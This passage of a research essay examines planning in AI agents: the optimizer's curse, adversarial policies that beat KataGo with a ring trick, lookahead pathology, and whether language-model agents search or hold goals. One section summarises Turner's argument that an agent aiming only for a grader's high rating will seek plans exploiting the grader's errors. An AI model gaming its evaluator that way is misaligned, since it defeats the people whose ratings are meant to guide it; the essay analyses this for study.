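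Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't peculiar to one training run. But they can't yet explain everything the agent does, such as when it switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan for no good reason. The agent's planning also has a limited range. A textbook search program needs more time on a larger grid, whereas this network's activations fade as a route gets longer, until the plan fails. The network trained on 10 by 10 grids and could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 by 25.

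## What maximising does when the value estimates are wrong

Both engineered and learned searches choose by an internal score, which can be wrong. In the Sokoban network this does little harm, since the route with the strongest activations is usually also the shortest. A more general problem is that when a planner picks the highest of many value estimates, that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

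### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a planner compares ten moves that are all truly worth 0.5, an even chance of winning. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The planner picks the highest of the ten, though, and that one is nearly always too high. The more moves it compares, the larger the gap becomes:

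| Moves compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value of the chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Gwern works out the numbers behind this table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred is 2.51 above it.

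Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest one should expect disappointment, even if no estimate is biased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If A is the chosen move and B is the move with the highest true value, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's error, its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as B's. Because the estimates are unbiased and which move is B doesn't depend on them, B's error averages zero, so A's must average zero or more.

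A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, which doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. In the table above, every move is equally good, so the planner loses nothing by its choice.

The optimizer's curse does more harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a position has ten familiar moves, each truly worth 0.6, which the planner estimates with a typical error of 0.02, and some unfamiliar moves, each worth 0.4, which it estimates with a typical error of 0.1. The planner wrongly picks an unfamiliar move about 10 percent of the time if there are ten of them, about 65 percent of the time if there are a hundred, and nearly always if there are a thousand, so it would play better if it considered fewer of them.

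The effect is weaker if the options differ a lot in true value or if their errors are similar. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate has a 75 percent chance of being too high, because the chooser takes an overestimated option whenever there is one. If the errors always match, the chance is 50 percent and the bias disappears. Two Go positions that differ by one move look much alike, so a network probably makes similar errors on both, and the examples with independent errors exaggerate the problem.

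Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and move it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w · (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the table above, the true values don't vary at all, so w is zero and every estimate becomes 0.5. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get these probabilities. A value network learns something like them. Because training penalises squared errors, the network does best to output the average result of similar positions if a position gives few clues about who will win. But training only enforces this for the kinds of position that appear in training.

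The curse can also affect training. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action, trains each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. That highest estimate tends to be too high, so the method learns inflated values and uses them in later targets. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, double Q-learning reduces the problem by using one value function to choose the action and another to evaluate it. An action that the first overrates by chance will usually get a more accurate estimate from the second. AlphaZero avoids this particular problem because it trains its values on the results of games.

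### When maximising is the best policy

In the exchange between Gwern and Turner about reward, a participant called faul_sname doubted that an agent does best by predicting the result of every action and taking the one it rates highest. Faul_sname argued that this is the best policy only if the predictions stay accurate even for options with extreme scores, nothing in the environment exploits errors in the agent's values, and no simpler rule does better and is easier to find with the same amount of training. Faul_sname didn't expect all three conditions to hold outside toy problems, and thought the first had already failed in Go.

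Gwern replied that inaccurate predictions usually don't matter, because a real agent can't optimise hard enough to reach the extreme errors. For example, a rat in a T-shaped maze can only go left or right. He added that overestimates can be useful because they make an agent try things, and that agents without a world model also suffer from wrong estimates.

The reply works well for the maze, since the higher of the estimates for two equally good options is on average only 0.56 standard deviations too high. It works less well for a Go search that compares thousands of positions, or for an agent that chooses among all the plans it could write down. Overestimates also help only if the agent survives the mistake and learns from it.

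Gwern said that agents without a world model tend to be easier for clever opponents to exploit than agents with one. In his account, DeepMind moved from AlphaGo to AlphaZero because methods that only adjust a policy couldn't fix AlphaGo's "delusions", positions that the program persistently misjudged.

He thought the possibility of a simpler rule was irrelevant wherever planning is useful at all, and objected that nobody had mentioned a limit on training before. He noted that AlphaZero and MuZero play Go better than any program he knows of that doesn't plan. Hamrick and colleagues' results complicate this a little, because a good simple rule existed for most of their tasks, although the agent had learned much of it from search.

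Gwern and faul_sname defend partly different claims. Faul_sname asks whether maximising is the best policy, while Gwern mostly argues that it beats not planning. A planner could have exploitable errors and still be better than anything else available.

### Agents that aim for a high score

Turner's *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* makes a wider argument about designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high rating, it has no reason to prefer a plan that produces diamonds over one that gets the same rating through an error in the grader. A clever enough actor will look for plans that exploit such errors if they score higher.

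He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and he chooses plans by imagining her rating. At first, both versions study. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve time near the teacher, so the boy studies a little less and hangs around the gym. A superintelligent version might find that she would rate some scribbles on a blackboard at ten million, compared with eight or nine for honest work.

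The problem Turner describes comes from errors in the grader's calculation, not from an agent tampering with the equipment that scores it. That calculation can happen inside the agent, as it does with a value network. The problem is worst for an agent that takes the argmax over all possible plans, because those include the plans whose scores are most wrong. Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

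In a comment under the essay, he says he doesn't think we "can or need to avoid planning per se". Someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the mistake will be small because they aren't searching for the project that would get the highest possible rating.

Hubinger pointed out that a grader can't be exploited if it gives the maximum score to one hand-picked plan and zero to everything else. Turner accepted this exception and limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves.

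A harder objection is that an agent that really wants diamonds must still rate its plans somehow, and those ratings may also contain errors. One commenter imagines an agent trained to earn money whose value function rates counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. The agent would print counterfeits and be satisfied with them, even though it never wanted a high rating for its own sake.

Another commenter replied that much depends on where the plans come from. Suppose a program generates 10,000 realistic pictures of faces and keeps the five that a flawed face detector scores highest. The commenter would bet that all five still show faces, whereas a search through all possible images would find meaningless patterns with even higher scores. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment, but the argument seems right. It also fits AlphaZero better than a simple choice between pursuing wins and pursuing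 high ratings. AlphaZero's search looks for positions that its network rates highly, but it examines a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and most of the moves it considers come from a policy prior that learned from earlier searches.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

If a superhuman Go program's value estimates were nearly always right, an opponent that played badly could not beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a policy, a value network and tree search, much as AlphaZero does. The attacker played thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but could not access the weights.

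The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then captures the whole ring. This also works against KataGo without the patch, even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human:

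| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but slowly. It won about 3 percent of games with 4,096 simulations per move and 28 percent with ten million, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are rough estimates because each comes from only 50 games.

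The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Its trick is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

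During these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until very late, often collapsing only one move before the attacker captures the ring. The network consistently misjudges one kind of position, unlike the random errors in the earlier examples, and the attacker deliberately steers the game towards it. Because the network rates these positions as very good for KataGo, its search doesn't steer away from them.

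Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, which is related to the chess program Leela, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with these rings. A later version beat the original attacker in all 50 test games with just 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

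Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. They attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to beat it. Finally, they built a new program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, was to blame. In every case, they could train an attacker that often won:

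| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, cheaper attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, costlier attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker in the third row that needed less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defender won only 4 percent of games once the defender ran 4,096 simulations. In the nine rounds, KataGo also quickly learned to win more than 95 percent of games against each attacker it trained against. But the next attacker would change the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and the network didn't transfer what it had learned to the new ring, even though people hardly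 notice these differences.

The attacker in the first row gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. It does this in a position where the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from capturing back. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

These results support Faul_sname's claim in the earlier exchange that even in Go, with perfect information and exact rules, a superhuman program's value estimates are not accurate enough to make it safe from exploitation. They also support Gwern's point that planning makes the program harder to exploit.

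### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but in some games it makes a program play worse. As *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out, an agent with exact values needs to look only one move ahead to play perfectly. With approximate values, a larger tree usually improves play, but not always. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* (2006), Nau and Beal discovered this around 1980 while trying to explain why minimax search works so well. They found that, in their models, minimax amplified the errors in the evaluations. Researchers called this effect lookahead pathology.

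Suppose every position has two legal moves. In a won position exactly one of them keeps the win, and in a lost position both lose. An evaluator labels positions as won or lost and mislabels 10 percent of them at random. The program starts from a won position, works back from the labels by minimax, and chooses at random if both moves get the same value.

| Moves looked ahead | Chance of choosing the winning move |
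|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |

The errors grow because a single wrong label can make a lost position look won. Both moves from a lost position lose, but the position looks won if either move is mislabelled as a win. With a 10 percent error rate for each move, that mistake occurs 19 percent of the time. Won positions are misjudged less often, but not by enough to offset this.

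The problem mostly doesn't occur in real games, and researchers have proposed several reasons. The usual one is that nearby positions resemble each other. In chess, a player who is a queen up will probably still be winning three moves later. The example instead gives each position an independent error. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a different reason by running the same program with two evaluators. Deeper search made the program worse when the evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised some of them earlier.

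Nau, Luštrek and colleagues combined the competing explanations into three factors in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). Pathology is most severe when each position has many legal moves, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluator can give only a few different scores. The example has only two moves per position, but it is as bad as possible on the other two factors. Nau and colleagues also found pathology in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that it was more common than people had thought.

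Those studies concerned minimax and similar methods. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether the kind of search that AlphaZero grew out of has the same problem. They built artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, which is the probability that a move other than the designated best one throws away a win. At a rate of 1, every won position has exactly one winning move, as in the example above. Using Stockfish, they estimated that the rate was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled.

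They then ran UCT, the standard Monte Carlo tree search without a learned policy, with between 10 and 100,000 simulations on 500 games for each setting. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many legal moves and when the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that a search that explores widely enough can get worse as it deepens, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. UCT averages the values it finds below a move, including values that follow replies no good opponent would choose. In the game with two moves per position, this averaging makes the winning and losing moves look more alike as the search deepens. After the opponent's reply, every position following the winning move is a win for the program, as are half of those following the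 losing move. Two moves later the shares are 75 and 62.5 percent, and two moves after that they are 69 and 66 percent.

This is a drawback of the averaging that Silver and colleagues defended as a way to cancel a network's errors. It probably matters less in AlphaZero, because the policy prior concentrates the search on a few good replies, but Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't test a search with a learned prior. They also didn't establish whether the problem arises in real games. MuZero's scores fall in some Atari games when it searches too much, but its inaccurate world model is a more likely reason.

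### What keeps the errors in check

When a search reaches the end of a game, it can use the actual result instead of an estimate. KataGo's games against the ring attacker show how late this can happen. In the games it lost, its predictions of the result were unusually bad until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. With ten million simulations, it searched far enough ahead to win some games, but it still lost most of them.

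Training on self-play corrects errors much earlier. The search steers towards positions that the network overrates, and training on the games lost from those positions corrects the overestimates. This is probably the main reason AlphaZero suffers less from the optimizer's curse than the planner with a thousand unfamiliar moves.

Self-play didn't expose the weakness with rings, probably because one network plays both sides. If it rates a ring of stones as safe, it won't try to capture the opponent's ring either, so the error doesn't show up in the games. After the vision transformer turned out to have the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely cause. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it plays. They also want a way of finding attacks that takes less computing power, since training the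 attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

A policy prior limits how many unfamiliar options the search considers. In the earlier example, a prior that let through ten of the hundred unfamiliar moves would cut the planner's error rate from about 65 percent to 10 percent. This protects an agent from mistakes caused by its own search, but not from an opponent who steers the game into strange positions. Once the attacker has done this to KataGo, every move KataGo can make leads to another strange position.

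By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, KataGo is as much an optimizer in these games as in any others, because it searches for high-scoring moves and finds ones that its network rates at over 99 percent. Demski's distinction describes the failure well, since KataGo succeeds at selection but fails at control. Under the predictive view, the answer depends on which goal we assume KataGo has. If we assume that it will find a way to win, we will be wrong in about 97 of every 100 games against this attacker when KataGo runs 4,096 simulations per move. If we assume that it plays towards positions its network rates highly, and we know how the network misjudges rings, we will expect it to build the ring and lose.

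## How the definitions apply to language-model agents

A researcher can find KataGo's value network in its code and change or remove it. Most AI agents in use in 2026 have no such part. They are built from language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A program runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. Whether such an agent has a world model, a value function and a choice rule depends partly on what its developers build around the model.

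| Design | What predicts the result of an action | What scores the options | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model joined to tree search | A simulator or proof checker | A learned value function | The search |
| Candidate answers ranked by a scorer | Nothing separate | A learned scorer | The highest score |
| Model that reasons in text, then acts | Nothing separate | Nothing separate | The model's own writing |

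### From tree search to a single chain of thought

AlphaProof is the closest of these to AlphaZero. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes it as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and each proof it finds helps train the model. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), it also has an AlphaZero-style value network.

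Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar system in more detail. Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In its search, a state is what remains to be proved and an action is a fragment of Lean code. Lean determines the states that follow, much as the rules of Go do for AlphaZero. One language model both proposes the actions and estimates the value of each state. There are too many possible fragments to list, so the search samples some from the model and uses their frequencies as the policy prior. An action may split a goal into several smaller ones that must all be proved, so the search picks the most promising action and then works on the hardest goal it leaves.

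Systems like these are optimizers under Hubinger and colleagues' structural definition, for the same reasons as AlphaZero. They also fit the behavioural definition well, since we can predict much of what they produce by assuming that they are trying to prove or disprove a given statement. Their value errors do less harm than KataGo's, which can lose it a game of Go. Overrating a proof step only wastes time, because the search has to continue until Lean accepts a complete proof. It is less clear how much the search contributes to the results, since Aristotle's model also writes a hidden chain of thought before each action.

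A simpler design has the language model write many answers and returns the one that a learned scorer rates highest. The Interconnects newsletter post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) sketches a version that scores each reasoning step instead of the whole answer. The design has an explicit score and an argmax, so the complete system is an optimizer under the structural definition, although it has no separate world model. But the final choice adds little optimisation, because picking the best of 64 answers supplies at most six bits of selection, while a 500-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 10^2500 possible texts. The model does nearly all the selection as it writes the answers, much as AlphaZero's prior leaves the search only a few moves to compare.

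An observer who has the 64 candidates and the scorer can predict the returned answer exactly. An observer who knows only how the scorer ranks texts will do much worse, because the highest-scoring text is almost certainly not among the candidates. Choosing from only 64 candidates also reduces, but does not eliminate, the selection of answers that the scorer scores too highly.

The third design is a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. OpenAI's publicity led many people to think that o1 ran a tree search. Interconnects first guessed that o1 used a scorer to compare possible next steps, but later argued that it writes a single long chain. On this account, OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and any search happened during training.

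Such a model may still predict and evaluate in its text. "If I delete this file, the tests will fail" is a prediction, and "that seems too risky" is an evaluation. Whether this makes it an optimizer under the structural definition depends on what counts as an explicit objective.

### Comparing options in prose and by a score

A reasoning model might write out three plans and conclude that one looks safest. It has compared options, but not necessarily with an explicit score. Changing AlphaZero's value estimates changes its search in a known way, but a reasoning model's written conclusion has no such fixed connection to what the model does next. The conclusion may determine the action, or the model may do something else.

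A language model can learn to write explicit scores, though. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters entirely on records of board games. Given a position and a move, it writes the next position. It can also list the legal moves and rate each with one of 64 tokens that stand for different chances of winning. One network therefore serves as world model, value function and policy. In chess tests, including some on random boards unlike any in real games, it wrote the correct next position at least 99.6 percent of the time.

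Schultz and colleagues used this model for search in two ways. In external search, an ordinary program ran MCTS and called the model to evaluate positions. This raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2923 without search to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. In internal search, the model carried out the search itself, without a separate program. The researchers trained it further on written-out search trees until it could list the best few moves, write the positions they led to, rate the replies, use those ratings to re-rate the first moves, and choose one. In one example, the model's initial ratings favoured a move to d6, but after looking one step further it found that a capture on g6 was the only winning move. The model played better when the researchers asked for larger trees.

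The internal search fits the structural definition well, because the text contains both the candidates and their scores. The search is still learned behaviour, since nothing outside the model forces it to output the highest-scoring move. It also depended on training data from game engines, which can score any position. Schultz and colleagues say it remains an open question how to design a good value function for general conversation. The experiment shows that a language model can search by explicit score in its own text, but not that ordinary reasoning models do.

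### Planning before the words appear

A language model might also plan inside its layers, as the Sokoban network does. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) provide the strongest recent test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Decoding a future word from the activations isn't enough, because a word can be predictable without being planned. For example, a model printing 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need to plan the later numbers.

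In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A good continuation is "an accountant", and the model must have already chosen "accountant" to get "an" right. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably wrote "an". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word in the activations that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely.

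This plan reaches only one word ahead. To test for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen used rhyming couplets, because Anthropic researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting a line, then wrote the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line with features for a different sound. The larger Qwen models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is decent given that the best of them rhymed correctly in only about 60 percent of ordinary couplets. But the rest of the line didn't prepare for the new rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model complete the line again, still steering it towards the new rhyme, it did no better with the altered line than with the original.

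So these models often pick a rhyme early but seldom build a line towards it. They are small by current standards, and planning improved with size. Two other studies find mostly short plans. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that information about future tokens falls off sharply with distance, though it grows as the text gets longer. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), how far ahead the models planned depended on the task. Models working on a formal grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models finding a path between two fixed points also encoded later steps.

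Reinforcement learning might lead to longer plans. In ordinary training, the model continues from the correct word in the text even if it predicted the wrong one, so failing to plan does little harm to its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own words, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this favours planning more strongly. Further training on instructions seems to matter less, since *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that it refines planning but doesn't create it.

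These experiments are all evidence of look-ahead. None of them found a model rating several continuations and choosing the best, so they don't show that a language model is an optimizer under the structural definition.

### How well a goal predicts what the agent does

The behavioural definition is easier to apply, because it needs only a goal and a record of what the agent did. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has a drawback here, since an agent that tries hard but lacks ability gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability:

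goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The researchers asked models to build towers from simulated blocks whose heights could be measured only roughly. They also tested each model separately on each part of the task to find out what it was capable of. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm. If it builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 cm over the random average out of a possible 2 cm.

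Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them, so its written evaluation didn't determine its action.

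The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, partly on models from 2024, and left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks goals, because its developers may have trained it to finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model's behaviour with what they could decode from its network. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to dense mazes.

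The model chose a best possible step 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. Its accuracy was 100 percent on open floor and 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so a preference for certain directions doesn't explain its success.

Some of the model's mistakes followed a pattern. When the route led through a locked door, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong steps were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from other texts to associate keys with progress in games.

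They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70 to 75 percent of squares correctly. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it located walls imprecisely. They worked out the best steps on the decoded grid and compared them with the steps the model took. On average, 57.9 percent of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

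That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure. There are only four possible steps, and two are often equally good, so some of the matches are coincidences. Overall, the real grid predicted about 87 percent of the model's steps, compared with 82.5 percent for the decoded map.

They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. The probe got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time using activations from before the reasoning, and 66.5 percent using those from after it. For longer plans, the earlier activations worked better. With them, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because routes often continue in a straight line. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 percent. The researchers think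 that reasoning shifts the model's focus from its surroundings to the next step. It is also possible that the model no longer needs to keep the plan in its activations once it has written it down.

The study's main limitation is that these maps and plans may not guide the model's behaviour. The researchers patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. This changed the model's actions only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. By contrast, Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network did change its route. The study also covers only one model, on small, fully visible grids.

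Another test for a goal is whether an agent fails consistently, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides a model's error into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. If one model always misses a target by 2 to the right and another misses by 2 to either side at random, both have an average squared error of 4, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

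Hägele and colleagues gave several reasoning models science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was also true when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

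RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. The measure does give odd results, since a broken program that always returned the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent despite having no goal. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. For example, a model might reason for longer because it is already confused, so the extra reasoning wouldn't be the cause of its inconsistency. The results are still decent evidence that no single wrong goal would predict most of these models' mistakes on hard tasks. But they don't show that the models lack the goal they were given, which may predict their successes quite well.

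### The dispute over reasoning models

Before reasoning models appeared, some alignment researchers expected training to produce networks that search, while others expected it to produce collections of heuristics. The second group argued that search takes much more computation for the same result, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. After OpenAI released o1, critics of this argument found it ironic that companies were now paying for enormous amounts of computation so that models could generate lines of thought and abandon the bad ones. The critics added that anyone could redirect this process by changing one compact part, either the prompt or whatever checks the results.

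The defenders of heuristics replied that they had always expected longer thinking to give better results, but they doubted that a network would contain an explicit goal that someone could replace, leaving the search to pursue the new one. Changing the prompt redirects any chatbot, including those that answer without reasoning at length, so it reveals little about search. The critics' second argument was that the point about efficiency applies only to generating and discarding options. It doesn't rule out the kind of search they had in mind, which uses constraints and heuristics to narrow the problem from the top down. This is largely the disagreement between Vendrov and Wentworth about what "search" means.

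Some facts about how reasoning models work favour the view that they use heuristics. If Interconnects is right about o1, the model has no search tree and no separate scorer. Interconnects also reports that the model Tulu 3 began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer after long training that rewarded only final results. So checking can develop as a habit without anyone building a search. The amount of reasoning can also be a learned response to text. As *what is reasoning* explains, GPT-OSS reasons less if its instructions contain the line "Reasoning: low", whereas in AlphaZero the program fixes the number of simulations.

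However, a language model that habitually proposes steps, checks them and backtracks does much of what a search algorithm does. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* notes that some theorem provers after AlphaProof replaced explicit search with the model's own reasoning. In Schultz and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote out search trees itself, which also shows that search doesn't need a separate program.

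Reasoning models therefore support the prediction of search in Wentworth's broad sense, but not yet the prediction of a replaceable goal inside the network. An experimenter could test how close written reasoning comes to an explicit score by stopping a model partway through its reasoning, changing "this plan fails" to "this plan works", and letting it continue. If the model then reliably chose that plan, its written verdicts would be serving as a value function. If it usually flagged or ignored the change, something else would be determining its choice.
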